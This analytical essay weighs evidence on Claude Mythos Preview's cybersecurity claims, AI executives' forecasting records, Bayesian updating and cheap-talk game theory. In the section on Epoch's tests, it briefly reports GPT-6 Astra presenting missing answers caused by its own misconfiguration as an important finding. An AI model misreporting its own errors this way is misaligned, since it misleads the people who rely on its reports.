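These results weaken one of the main skeptical arguments. Newport saw only incremental progress on CyberGym, an older benchmark, because Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and Opus 4.6 had scored 66.6%. Epoch AI uses a revised score of 74% for Opus 4.6, which makes the gap smaller still, but it also suspects that CyberGym is essentially saturated. On ExploitGym, the harder follow-up to CyberGym, Mythos Preview succeeded about ten times as often as Opus 4.6.

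Anthropic's best-known figure needs more qualification. In Anthropic's test, Mythos Preview exploited flaws in part of the Firefox browser in 181 of 250 attempts, or 72%, while Opus 4.6 succeeded in two of 250. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* points out that every attempt began with an already known flaw, that Anthropic had removed several of the browser's defenses, and that nobody had independently repeated the test. Most of the successes also relied on the same two flaws. When Anthropic removed those flaws, the rate of full success fell to 4.4%.

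The 72% is therefore weak evidence of how often the model could break into a real browser. But Opus 4.6 had the same advantages in the main test and succeeded only twice, so the comparison between the models is still informative. That comparison and the academic benchmarks support Anthropic's claim of a leap in the ability to exploit flaws.

### Finding flaws

No comparable benchmark exists for finding flaws, so the evidence is mostly counts. Epoch AI found that the number of serious flaws recorded each month by 21 notable organizations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. By 2 June, Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

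But spending on the search had also risen sharply, partly because Anthropic was paying for it. An organization that searches ten times as hard will find more flaws even if its tools are no better. Measuring the model's contribution would require giving old and new models the same budget and code.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an internal Anthropic test of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Anthropic ran each model once on roughly 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and graded the worst crash it could cause. Opus 4.6 caused about 250 to 275 crashes in the two mildest categories, and Mythos Preview caused 595. Mythos Preview also took complete control of ten programs, which Opus 4.6 never did. These results fit the view that Mythos Preview improved more at exploiting flaws than at finding them.

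The best-known contrary case is curl, a data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices. Someone with access to Mythos scanned curl's 178,000 lines of code and sent its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, a report listing five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Stenberg's team concluded that three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug, and one was a real vulnerability of low severity. Stenberg described the result on his blog, in *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), and wrote that the hype around the model had been "primarily marketing".

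Curl was an unusually hard test. Other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes in the previous eight to ten months, so the easier flaws were gone. Stenberg acknowledged this and added that Mythos might do better on other code. He also praised how the report described about twenty other bugs, with hardly any false alarms.

Yet a few weeks later, curl had twelve confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for its next release, and researchers using AI were sending in more than one report a day. Either a single scan was too shallow to test Mythos fairly, or Mythos missed flaws that people with other tools could find.

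A second challenge came from AISLE, which sells AI tools for finding and repairing software flaws and so competes with Anthropic's program. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave eight small, cheap models code containing flaws that Anthropic had showcased. All eight found the flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, but only one fully worked out a subtler, 27-year-old flaw in another system, OpenBSD.

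Fort did the hardest part of the search for the models by giving them the faulty section of code and some context. Mythos Preview had to find the faulty section in a whole program. Fort says his experiment does not show that small models could do this on their own.

The small models also raised many false alarms. Fort gave six of them a corrected version of the FreeBSD code, three times each, and in 12 of the 18 runs the model still reported a vulnerability. Suppose a program has 10,000 sections and 10 of them contain flaws. A model that caught all 10 but wrongly flagged two-thirds of the rest would also produce more than 6,600 false reports. The false-alarm rate would probably be lower on ordinary code, which looks less like a known flaw, but someone would still have to separate the real flaws from the false reports. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's real advantage in finding flaws may be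 that it raises fewer false alarms and is better at judging which flaws matter.

Many skeptics relied on this one experiment. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* lists the security expert Bruce Schneier, the AI critic Gary Marcus and Newport among those who cited it. Newport also cited the head of the AI company Hugging Face, who was describing the same test, so he effectively counted it twice. A reader pointed this out below his essay.

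There is better evidence that other models can find such flaws. The security company Vidoc tried to reproduce the OpenBSD result with publicly available models. Opus 4.6 succeeded in all three attempts and GPT-5.4 failed in all three, according to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*. In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort reports that AISLE and Anthropic were each credited with three published vulnerabilities in the same FreeBSD release cycle. The sample is small and comes from an interested party, but it consists of real discoveries rather than tests on code that someone had already singled out.

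### "Thousands" of serious flaws

When Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, human experts had checked only a small fraction of them. Carlini and colleagues report that the company's contractors had reviewed 198 and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases. Anthropic assumed the rest would be similar. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* objected mainly to this extrapolation from a small sample.

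Anthropic sent the most severe findings to reviewers first, so the 198 in the sample may have differed from the rest. The sample was large enough that, if Anthropic had chosen it at random, the true rate of agreement would probably lie between 85% and 93%.

Reviewers have checked many more findings since then. The table combines May figures from Help Net Security with November figures from Anthropic's (2026) disclosure dashboard. The November figures include findings by other Claude models.

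| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the models reported | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Repaired | 97 | 629 |

The outside firms confirmed 94% of the findings they had reviewed by November, so there is now good evidence for thousands of real flaws. Anthropic pays these firms, and it sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports to maintainers without the firms' review. The low number of repairs does not mean the other reports were wrong, because volunteers maintain much of this software and repairs take time.

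The evidence that the flaws were serious is weaker. In open-source software, Mythos Preview rated 6,202 of its findings high or critical in severity. By May, reviewers had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed 90.6% as real but only 62.4% as serious, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch*. If the same share held for the rest, about 3,900 of the 6,202 would be serious. The claim of "thousands" would then be correct, though the model's severity ratings were too high.

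Published cases also suggest that Mythos overrates the severity of flaws. Help Net Security examined 27 flaws that had received official identifiers. Mythos had rated eight of them critical, but outside scorers and the maintainers agreed with only one of those ratings. In one case, the rating did not account for the privileged, password-like credential an attacker would already need, which made the flaw minor.

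Anthropic gave outsiders a way to check some of its claims later. For flaws it could not yet describe safely, it published a hash, a short code computed from a document. Anyone who later receives the document can recompute the code to confirm that nobody has altered the text. By November the company's ledger held 7,349 codes. These can show that Anthropic did not invent a finding after the fact, but not that an undisclosed flaw is real or serious.

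### The six-to-18-month lead

Graham's forecast was in doubt the day he made it, because the same Axios article reported that OpenAI was finalizing a similar model for a small group of companies. GPT-5.5 had nearly caught up with Mythos within a month, according to AISI's first comparison.

Epoch AI's index suggests a longer lead. A rival exactly on trend would have matched the April version of Mythos Preview after about seven months, which is within Graham's range. But OpenAI was already three months ahead of trend. If it stayed there, it would have needed only about four months, less than Graham's minimum. Epoch's estimates are uncertain enough that the true figure could be well above or below six months.

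The size of Mythos Preview's lead depends on the test. *How good is Mythos* compared the published scores and found that Mythos Preview was essentially tied with GPT-5.5 and at most a few weeks ahead of the trend. On ExploitBench, however, no rival came close under the standard conditions. An average across older tests tends to hide a lead that appears mainly on the hardest tasks.

The forecast also did not define catching up. Defenders care most about when attackers can use such a model, which may be long after a rival has built one. OpenAI put strict limits on the public versions of GPT-5.5 and reserved less restricted ones for vetted security professionals. Because of these limits, the absence of a disaster after GPT-5.5's launch, which some skeptics cited, is weak evidence of how dangerous an unrestricted model would be.

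On 22 May, Cheng and colleagues predicted that models at the level of Mythos would be widely available in six to 12 months, which moved the latest predicted date from October 2027 to May 2027. Less than three weeks later, on 9 June, Anthropic released a model of this class, Fable 5, to the public (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public*).

### The argument over motive

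Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called Anthropic's approach "fear-based marketing". The phrase conflates three questions: whether Anthropic believed its warning, whether the company stood to gain from it, and whether the warning was right.

Anthropic clearly stood to gain. Tom's Hardware argues that a restricted release suited a company that wants to sell to large firms and governments, and that Anthropic has often used its reputation for caution in its sales pitch. The partners who received free use in April were also potential customers, and Anthropic added about 150 more organizations in June. OpenAI had used the same tactic in 2019, issuing similar warnings about its own technology when Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, worked there.

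It is harder to tell what Anthropic believed. Rob Wiblin argued in 80,000 Hours' *How scary is Claude Mythos* (2026) that withholding the model cost Anthropic a great deal of revenue. A company that cared only about sales would presumably have sold it. But this argument works only if Anthropic could have sold the model in April. Graham told Axios that the company had never formally planned to make that version generally available, and a skeptic can add that it may not have been ready. The wait for a public model of the same class also lasted only two months, so Anthropic may not have lost much revenue.

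Another reply is that AI companies did not invent these fears. The AI researcher David Krueger told Canadian members of parliament that concern about human extinction from AI goes back decades, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, according to openparliament.ca. He called the idea that it was a corporate publicity stunt "demonstrably false", but conceded that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote their products. This history makes it more plausible that Anthropic's leaders were sincere, but it does not show that they described Claude Mythos accurately. Krueger was also talking about extinction rather than hacking.

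If warning of danger generally helped sales, we might expect more companies to do it. But the leaders of Nvidia, Meta and Amazon have mostly played down the risk of human extinction from AI. This is weak evidence against the marketing explanation, because a warning may help a company known for caution but hurt others.

OpenAI's behavior fits either view of Anthropic's motive. It restricted its own cybersecurity models soon after Anthropic did, perhaps because it saw the same danger or because it saw that the approach attracted attention. Altman also said that OpenAI was getting "similar results to Anthropic" with its own model, as 80,000 Hours reported. He had an interest in convincing customers that OpenAI was not behind. But if he was right, Anthropic's description of what these models could do was accurate, whatever its reasons for publicizing it.

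Stenberg's conclusion has a similar weakness. His team showed that one scan did little for curl, which is useful evidence about the model's ability but not about why Anthropic made the announcement, because a company can sincerely overestimate its own model. Proof of a commercial motive also would not have changed the results from AISI, a government body with nothing to sell.

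## How accurate are executives' forecasts, and how far should a forecaster trust them?

The best-known forecasts by AI executives have mostly set dates that were too early, while many independent forecasters expected slower progress than occurred. A forecaster should therefore give an executive's date some weight without accepting it as given, and can work out how much weight with simple arithmetic.

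### Amodei and the share of code written by AI

On 10 March 2025, Dario Amodei said of AI writing 90% of code, "I think we'll be there in three to six months." He added that AI might be "writing essentially all of the code" within twelve months. The transcript is in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025).

The first deadline passed in September 2025, and the best-known assessment of the forecast is Amodei's own. In early 2026 he said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that it had come true in at least some places, including Anthropic. But when he made the forecast in March 2025, he was answering a question about jobs across the economy and referred to "the code" without naming a company, so his listeners would naturally have thought he meant programming in general.

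On that reading, the forecast was almost certainly wrong. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's median researcher by agent use was still using coding agents "only in modest amounts" at the start of 2026. If agents had not yet taken over coding at a company that builds them, they probably had not at banks and retailers. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI counts some managers as researchers and its figures may leave out simpler tools that finish a line of code.

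Amodei was right about the direction. By October 2026, OpenAI's agents were working the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher every day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

He made a better forecast on the same evening in March 2025. Anthropic sorts its models into safety levels, and the third is for models that could help an unskilled person make biological or chemical weapons. "We may actually hit that this year," Amodei said. In May 2025 Anthropic applied the third level's safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, without having established that the model was that dangerous. Amodei knew far more about Anthropic's next model than about how programmers elsewhere would work six months later.

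Looking back on the podcast, Amodei said the technology had advanced about as he expected, give or take a year or two. An error of that size is small in a forecast about the next decade, but it is longer than the whole period his forecast about code covered. He also said he might not have predicted that coding in particular would advance so far.

His boldest forecast is still unresolved. In March 2025 he gave a 70% or 80% chance that models would match Nobel Prize winners across many fields within two to four years, or between March 2027 and March 2029.

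### Musk's dates for artificial general intelligence

In July 2020 Elon Musk told The New York Times that AI would be "vastly smarter than humans" in less than five years. In May 2022 he posted that he would be surprised if artificial general intelligence (AGI) had not arrived by 2029. AGI usually means AI that can match people at nearly all intellectual work. In March 2024 he posted that AI would probably be "smarter than any single human next year". At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, he said this might happen by the end of the year and would happen no later than 2027.

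Musk in effect acknowledged that his 2020 and 2024 forecasts were wrong, because in 2026 he was still predicting what he had expected by 2025. His deadline was 21 months away in March 2024, and in January 2026 the latest date he gave was still 23 months away. By September 2026 he was describing AGI as something that Grok 5 might achieve.

A forecast date that keeps moving is little help in predicting when AGI will arrive. But the changes do not show that AGI is far away, and the 2029 forecast could still prove correct. That forecast will be hard to judge because Musk did not specify a test, and OpenAI has already declared that the AGI era has begun.

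### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025, Sam Altman announced that OpenAI aimed to build an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028 (Harvey, 2025, *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*). He conceded on X that the company might "totally fail".

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had met the first goal "according to our measurements". It defined a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) objected that the company had itself set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the result.

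Much of the evidence in the announcement measured researchers' activity. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, and researchers were running more experiments than ever, though OpenAI noted that its computing capacity had also grown. To measure success, OpenAI had an AI system classify task outcomes and excluded the uncertain ones. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

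Those interventions fit OpenAI's definition, which allows for human direction. But a few days is much longer than eight hours, and the text of the announcement gives no success rate for tasks of that length. OpenAI probably met the goal in the sense that its agents sometimes finish such tasks with help.

### Three measurements of automated research

OpenAI published more detailed figures in November 2026. It estimated that in October its agents, working without human intervention, completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%.

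The success rates behind these averages vary widely by kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The average can therefore rise even if the agents do not improve. If researchers delegated only these two kinds of work and the share of monitoring tasks rose from 10% to 40%, the overall success rate would rise from 30% to 47%. The Rundown AI notes that OpenAI's mix of tasks did change, so part of the reported increase may reflect better choices about what to delegate. The average could also understate improvement, because researchers who trust their agents more may give them harder work.

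METR instead measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time it takes people, that the model completes with 50% success. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure. Kwa, West and colleagues timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, gave the same tasks to models, and fitted a curve to each model's success rate as the tasks got longer to find where it crossed 50%. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. The best public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's newer and harder tasks.

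Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the requirements on average in October. Epoch would hand over a task only to a model that met all of them. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch tested six models the following month, including the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and none met that standard on any task.

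| | OpenAI | METR | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Work that researchers chose to give to agents | Mostly software tasks with checkable answers | Epoch's own work, including design and research planning |
| Meaning of success | The agent finishes without human help | The model passes half the time | The output meets every requirement for an employee |
| Result | 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks | Time horizon doubles every 3.6 months | No model passed any task |

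The first two results seem to conflict. METR found that models succeed half the time on tasks of up to 27 hours, while OpenAI's agents succeeded slightly less than half the time on tasks of two to four hours. Much of the gap may come from whose working time is used to measure a task's length. In a small experiment, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took roughly 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in a program as the people who maintained it. If the same ratio applied here, a task that took an outsider 27 hours would take an insider about 1.5 to 5.5 hours.

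The tasks also differ in how clearly they define success. METR's time-horizon tasks come with complete instructions and a way to check the answer, while a researcher's request may leave much unstated. OpenAI reported that its models do worse on tasks from its staff than on METR's original tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

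Epoch's result looks worse partly because of its strict pass mark. If a task has ten requirements and a model has an independent 65% chance of meeting each one, it will meet all ten only 1.3% of the time. To pass half the time, it would need a 93% chance on each. Real requirements are not independent, but the example shows how a model can do most of a job well and still almost never produce finished work.

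Some of the failures were serious, though. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about the models, which would have misled an employee who didn't catch the mistake.

Epoch's choice of tasks also affected the result, because a test that drops each task once AI can do it will make AI look unable to do the job. Fable 5.1 could usually complete a simple chart-making task in one try, so Hong and colleagues removed it, and Epoch now partly automates that work.

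Epoch AI found that recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and companies can train models on the results. METR's tests of judgment gave results closer to Epoch's. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Newsroom America reports that newer models such as Opus 5.5 reached a level METR calls "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

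All three measurements are therefore compatible. They support OpenAI's claim to have an assistant for well-defined tasks, but they provide much less evidence about its goal of an automated researcher by March 2028. Such a researcher would also have to choose worthwhile questions and notice when an experiment had gone wrong.

### Forecasts that were too cautious

Skeptics have made the opposite error of underestimating AI progress, most clearly in mathematics. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, how likely AI was to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The experts gave it an 8.6% chance, and the superforecasters gave it 2.3%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

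The Brier score, one way to grade such forecasts, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. The experts scored (0.086 − 1)², or 0.84, and the superforecasters scored 0.95. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. Both groups missed badly, though a single question is weak evidence of a forecaster's overall skill.

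No comparable project appears to have scored AI executives systematically. Most of their forecasts are hard to score because they come without a probability or a clear test. Amodei's forecast about Nobel-level models has a probability, so someone could score it once people agreed on what would count as it coming true.

The mathematician Terence Tao was also too cautious. When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath in November 2024, Tao predicted that the hardest problems would "resist AIs for several years at least". Less than two years later, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had solved all but one of the private problems in Tier 4, a harder set that Epoch added after the launch.

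Progress on unsolved problems was even more surprising. In October 2025, Kevin Weil made a false claim about ten Erdős problems, which gave people reason to doubt what OpenAI said next about mathematics. Seven months later, however, OpenAI's model disproved the unit distance conjecture. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a large collection of further results, including a computer-checked proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounted in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). The conjecture is central to the question of how closely a computer can approximate the best answer to certain hard problems.

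The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI withdrew three of the collection's manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. These mistakes are a good reason to check each result separately, but they do not affect the computer-verified proofs.

Even people who follow AI closely have revised their forecasts upward. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon of any AI model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a likely range of 15 to 40 hours. The leading model's time horizon was then about five hours. By March, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra called the January forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

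But the 12-hour estimate had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long and often had to guess how long people would need. In November, METR reported 27 hours, which is close to Cotra's original January forecast. METR had changed the tasks by then, so the figure does not prove that forecast right, but it suggests that forecasters can overcorrect after a single surprising result.

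Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he predicted that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change. That progress may not carry over to AI research, because a computer can check a proof in minutes, while a new idea for training a model may take months to test.

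Other forecasters reacted to METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) moved strongly toward expecting full automation of AI research soon, but only moderately toward expecting a runaway acceleration afterward, because a shortage of computing power could still slow progress. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) observed that a naive extrapolation puts AI less than a year from fully improving itself. These reactions rest on the same redacted report, so they should not count as independent evidence.

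### How to update on a claim

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that a laboratory has some ability, and the laboratory then announces that it does. How much the forecaster should change that estimate depends on how often the laboratory would make this claim if it were true and how often if it were false. The numbers below are invented to show the method.

Suppose the laboratory would make the claim 90% of the time if it had the ability and 30% of the time if it did not. Among 100 such laboratories, 20 would have the ability, and 18 of those would claim it. Of the 80 without the ability, 24 would also claim it. So 18 of the 42 laboratories making the claim would have the ability, and the estimate rises from 20% to 43%.

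If the laboratory would make the claim equally often whether or not it was true, the announcement contains no information. At a rate of 90% in both cases, there would be 18 true claims and 72 false ones, and the estimate would stay at 20%. Announcements from an executive who claims a breakthrough every month, whatever has happened in the laboratory, are nearly as uninformative.

Suppose outsiders run a test that a laboratory passes 80% of the time if it has the ability and 10% of the time if it does not. On average, 14.4 of the 18 truthful laboratories would pass, and so would 2.4 of the other 24. A pass raises the estimate from 43% to 14.4/16.8, or 86%. A failure lowers it to 14%, below the forecaster's starting estimate.

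The same calculation is shorter with odds. A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4. The executive is three times as likely to make the claim if it is true (90% against 30%), so the odds become 3 to 4. The test result is eight times as likely if the claim is true, so the odds become 24 to 4, or 6 to 1.

A common mistake is to count the same claim more than once. If ten websites repeat the laboratory's announcement, the forecaster should still multiply the odds by three only once. Multiplying twice would raise the estimate from 43% to 69% without any new evidence.

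A laboratory's silence can also be evidence. In the example, only 2 of the 58 laboratories that say nothing have the ability, so silence would lower the estimate to about 3%. Real laboratories often hide their progress from rivals, so their silence is much weaker evidence.

### What makes a claim more believable

The starting estimate matters as much as the claim. If the trend already predicted the level a laboratory says it has reached, a forecaster might start at 50%, and the same announcement would raise the estimate to 75%. A claim to be far ahead of the trend needs better evidence because the forecaster starts from a lower estimate.

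A speaker's track record affects both rates, but it is only of much use when the past claims are similar to the new one. Musk's missed dates for AGI are a good reason to discount his next date. They are weaker evidence about whether xAI has reported a benchmark score correctly, and Epoch AI's test of Grok 4 came close to the company's figure. Forecasters can also correct for a consistent error, for example by adding a year when an executive's predicted dates are usually a year too early.

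Precision helps because a specific false claim is easier to expose. If naming the exact task and model version cut the rate of false claims from 30% to 10%, the estimate in the example would rise to 69% instead of 43%. Numbers alone do not make a claim precise. Amodei gave a percentage and a deadline but did not say whose code he meant, and Anthropic did not define "catching up" when it forecast its lead with Mythos.

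A mistaken post on X usually has little consequence for an executive, but a false statement in a document for investors can be expensive, so a company afraid of overstating its progress there may end up understating it. In its filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, defined as progress at twice the fastest sustained earlier rate, plausibly because of AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

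Inside knowledge makes an executive's claim more believable only if it bears on that claim and the executive has reason to report it honestly. An executive can know whether an unreleased model passed a test last week, but insiders may struggle to say how much AI is speeding up their own research. According to METR, much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to interpret it.

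## Why would anyone react to a claim they cannot check?

A laboratory can have good reason to act on a rival's claim that it cannot check. The claim is more believable if lying would have hurt the rival more than it helped. Even if the claim is doubtful, ignoring it may be too risky. Suppose being overtaken would cost a laboratory $100 million, and spending $15 million now would prevent it. The laboratory should spend the money if it thinks the claim has more than a 15% chance of being true.

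Economists have built simple models of how much a listener should believe a claim they cannot check, and of what competitors do once they believe it. These models assume that laboratories weigh their choices carefully, and most of the numbers in them are invented. They can show which circumstances make a claim believable or dangerous, but not how often those circumstances occur.

### Cheap talk

Cheap talk is a statement that costs nothing to make and the listener cannot check. In the standard model, published by the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel in 1982, one party knows something the other does not and sends a message. The other party then acts on whatever it has learned from the message.

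Suppose investors will pay more for a laboratory's shares if they think it is ahead of its rivals. The laboratory gains by saying "we lead" whether it is ahead or behind, so it always says so. Investors who understand this learn nothing from the statement and keep their earlier estimate. Economists call this a babbling equilibrium, where "equilibrium" means that nobody can do better by changing only their own behavior.

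Crawford and Sobel showed that cheap talk can carry some information if the speaker wants to exaggerate only a little. Suppose a laboratory's capability, *x*, is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Investors want to estimate *x* correctly, while the laboratory wants their estimate to be too high by an amount *b*, say 0.1. Investors cannot trust an exact figure. If they believed it, the laboratory would add 0.1, and if they subtracted 0.1 to correct for this, the laboratory would add 0.2.

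Investors can trust a vaguer statement, though. Suppose the laboratory says "low" if *x* is below 0.3 and "high" otherwise. Investors then estimate 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high", the midpoints of the two ranges. A laboratory at 0.2 would like an estimate of 0.3. Saying "low" gets it closer to that than "high" would, so it tells the truth. A laboratory at exactly 0.3 would like an estimate of 0.4, which is halfway between the two estimates, so it has no preference.

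In general, the boundary between "low" and "high" is at 1/2 − 2*b*. Once *b* reaches 1/4, the boundary disappears and no message carries any information. For an executive who always wants to look as strong as possible, *b* is well above 1/4.

Precision makes a claim more believable only if someone will eventually check it. Crawford and Sobel's listener never can, so this result does not conflict with that idea. Most claims about AI models are cheap talk only until the model is released, after which outsiders can test it and remember who exaggerated.

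### One boast, two audiences

A public claim reaches rivals as well as investors. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) shows that addressing two audiences at once can make a statement believable even if neither would have believed it in private.

Let *v* be what the laboratory gains if investors believe the truth instead of the opposite, and let *w* be what it gains if the rival does. Either number can be negative. The laboratory will be honest with investors in private only if *v* is at least zero both when it is ahead and when it is behind. It will be honest in public if the sum *v* + *w* is at least zero in both cases. Here is an example with invented numbers:

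| True position | *v* (investors) | *w* (rival) | *v* + *w* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead | +10 | −6 | +4 |
| Behind | −4 | +6 | +2 |

In private, this laboratory would always tell investors that it was ahead and the rival that it was behind. In public, it has to tell both the same thing. If it is ahead, saying so brings investment worth 10, which outweighs the loss of 6 from provoking the rival to speed up. If it is behind, claiming to be ahead would bring investment worth only 4, which is less than the same loss of 6. The laboratory therefore tells the truth in public in both cases, an effect Farrell and Gibbons call mutual discipline.

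Provoking a rival can hurt a laboratory, but that alone does not make its boast believable. If investment were worth 10 to the laboratory even when it was behind, it would boast whether it was ahead or behind, and nobody could learn anything from the boast. A boast is informative only if a laboratory gains from boasting when it is ahead but not when it is behind. Real laboratories may not meet this condition. A struggling company may need investment more than a successful one, and a company with a real lead may lose the most if its rivals speed up.

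A rival usually doesn't know which incentives a laboratory faces, so it may believe a boast only in part. Suppose half of all laboratories are ahead. Suppose also that half of laboratories, whether ahead or behind, have the incentives in the table and boast only if they are ahead, while the rest always boast. Every laboratory that is ahead will then boast, and so will half of those that are behind. Two-thirds of boasts are therefore true, and hearing one raises the rival's estimate of the chance that the laboratory is ahead from 50% to 67%. Boasting works as long as 67% is enough to make investors invest and rivals speed up.

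Honesty is not guaranteed even when it is possible. If listeners ignore everything a laboratory says, the laboratory has no reason to choose its words carefully, so they are right to ignore it. Farrell and Gibbons also considered only two possible states of the world. McLean (2008), in *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, added a third and found cases in which a speaker is believable in private but not in public. Experiments give the theory some support. Battaglini and Makarov, in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, found that people communicated more information in games where honesty is possible in theory, and that adding an audience changed what the speaker communicated.

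A speaker can also try to be more convincing by giving something up. Kartik's *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* (2005) describes how the theorists David Austen-Smith and Jeffrey Banks studied whether openly wasting money can let a speaker credibly communicate more. Withholding a model from sale, as Anthropic did with Mythos, looks like a similar sacrifice, but it is convincing only if outsiders have some evidence that the company could have sold the model.

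### Why proof makes silence informative

A laboratory that can offer proof faces a different choice. It cannot lie, but it can say nothing.

Suppose five laboratories have scores of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 on a test, and each can publish an audited result for free. Investors value a silent laboratory at the average score of all the silent ones. If nobody publishes, that average is 60, so the laboratory with 100 does better by publishing. The average of the other four is 50, so the laboratory with 80 publishes too. The average then falls to 40 and the laboratory with 60 publishes, followed by the one with 40. Only the laboratory with 20 has nothing to gain, and investors can work out its score from its silence. Economists call this unraveling.

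Unraveling stops early if publishing is expensive. If it cost the equivalent of 15 points, the laboratory with 40 would stay silent, because publishing would leave it with 25 and silence would leave it with 30. Investors then couldn't tell it apart from the laboratory with 20. Silence also reveals less if outsiders don't know whether a laboratory has run the test.

The argument also assumes that every laboratory would want to publicize a high score. If some hide strong results from their rivals, a laboratory that stays silent could be the weakest or the strongest.

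### What rivals do when they know the gap

Believing a claim about a rival's capability can make a race safer or more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) compares races in which teams know different amounts about one another. *AI & Society* published a version of the model in 2016.

Each team has a capability, equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in a disaster for everyone. A team receives 1 if it builds the AI successfully, 1 − *e* if another team does, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* measures hostility between the teams. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021)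 explains that an *e* of 0.4 means a team considers losing to a rival 40% as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams both know the gap between their capabilities, *Δ*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *Δ*. Winning that way is worth about *s* − *Δ* to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The leader can therefore choose safety as high as *Δ*/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, without giving the follower a reason to overtake it. When *e* is 1, a gap of 0.8 allows safety of 0.8 and leaves a 20% chance of disaster, while a gap of 0.2 leaves an 80% chance.

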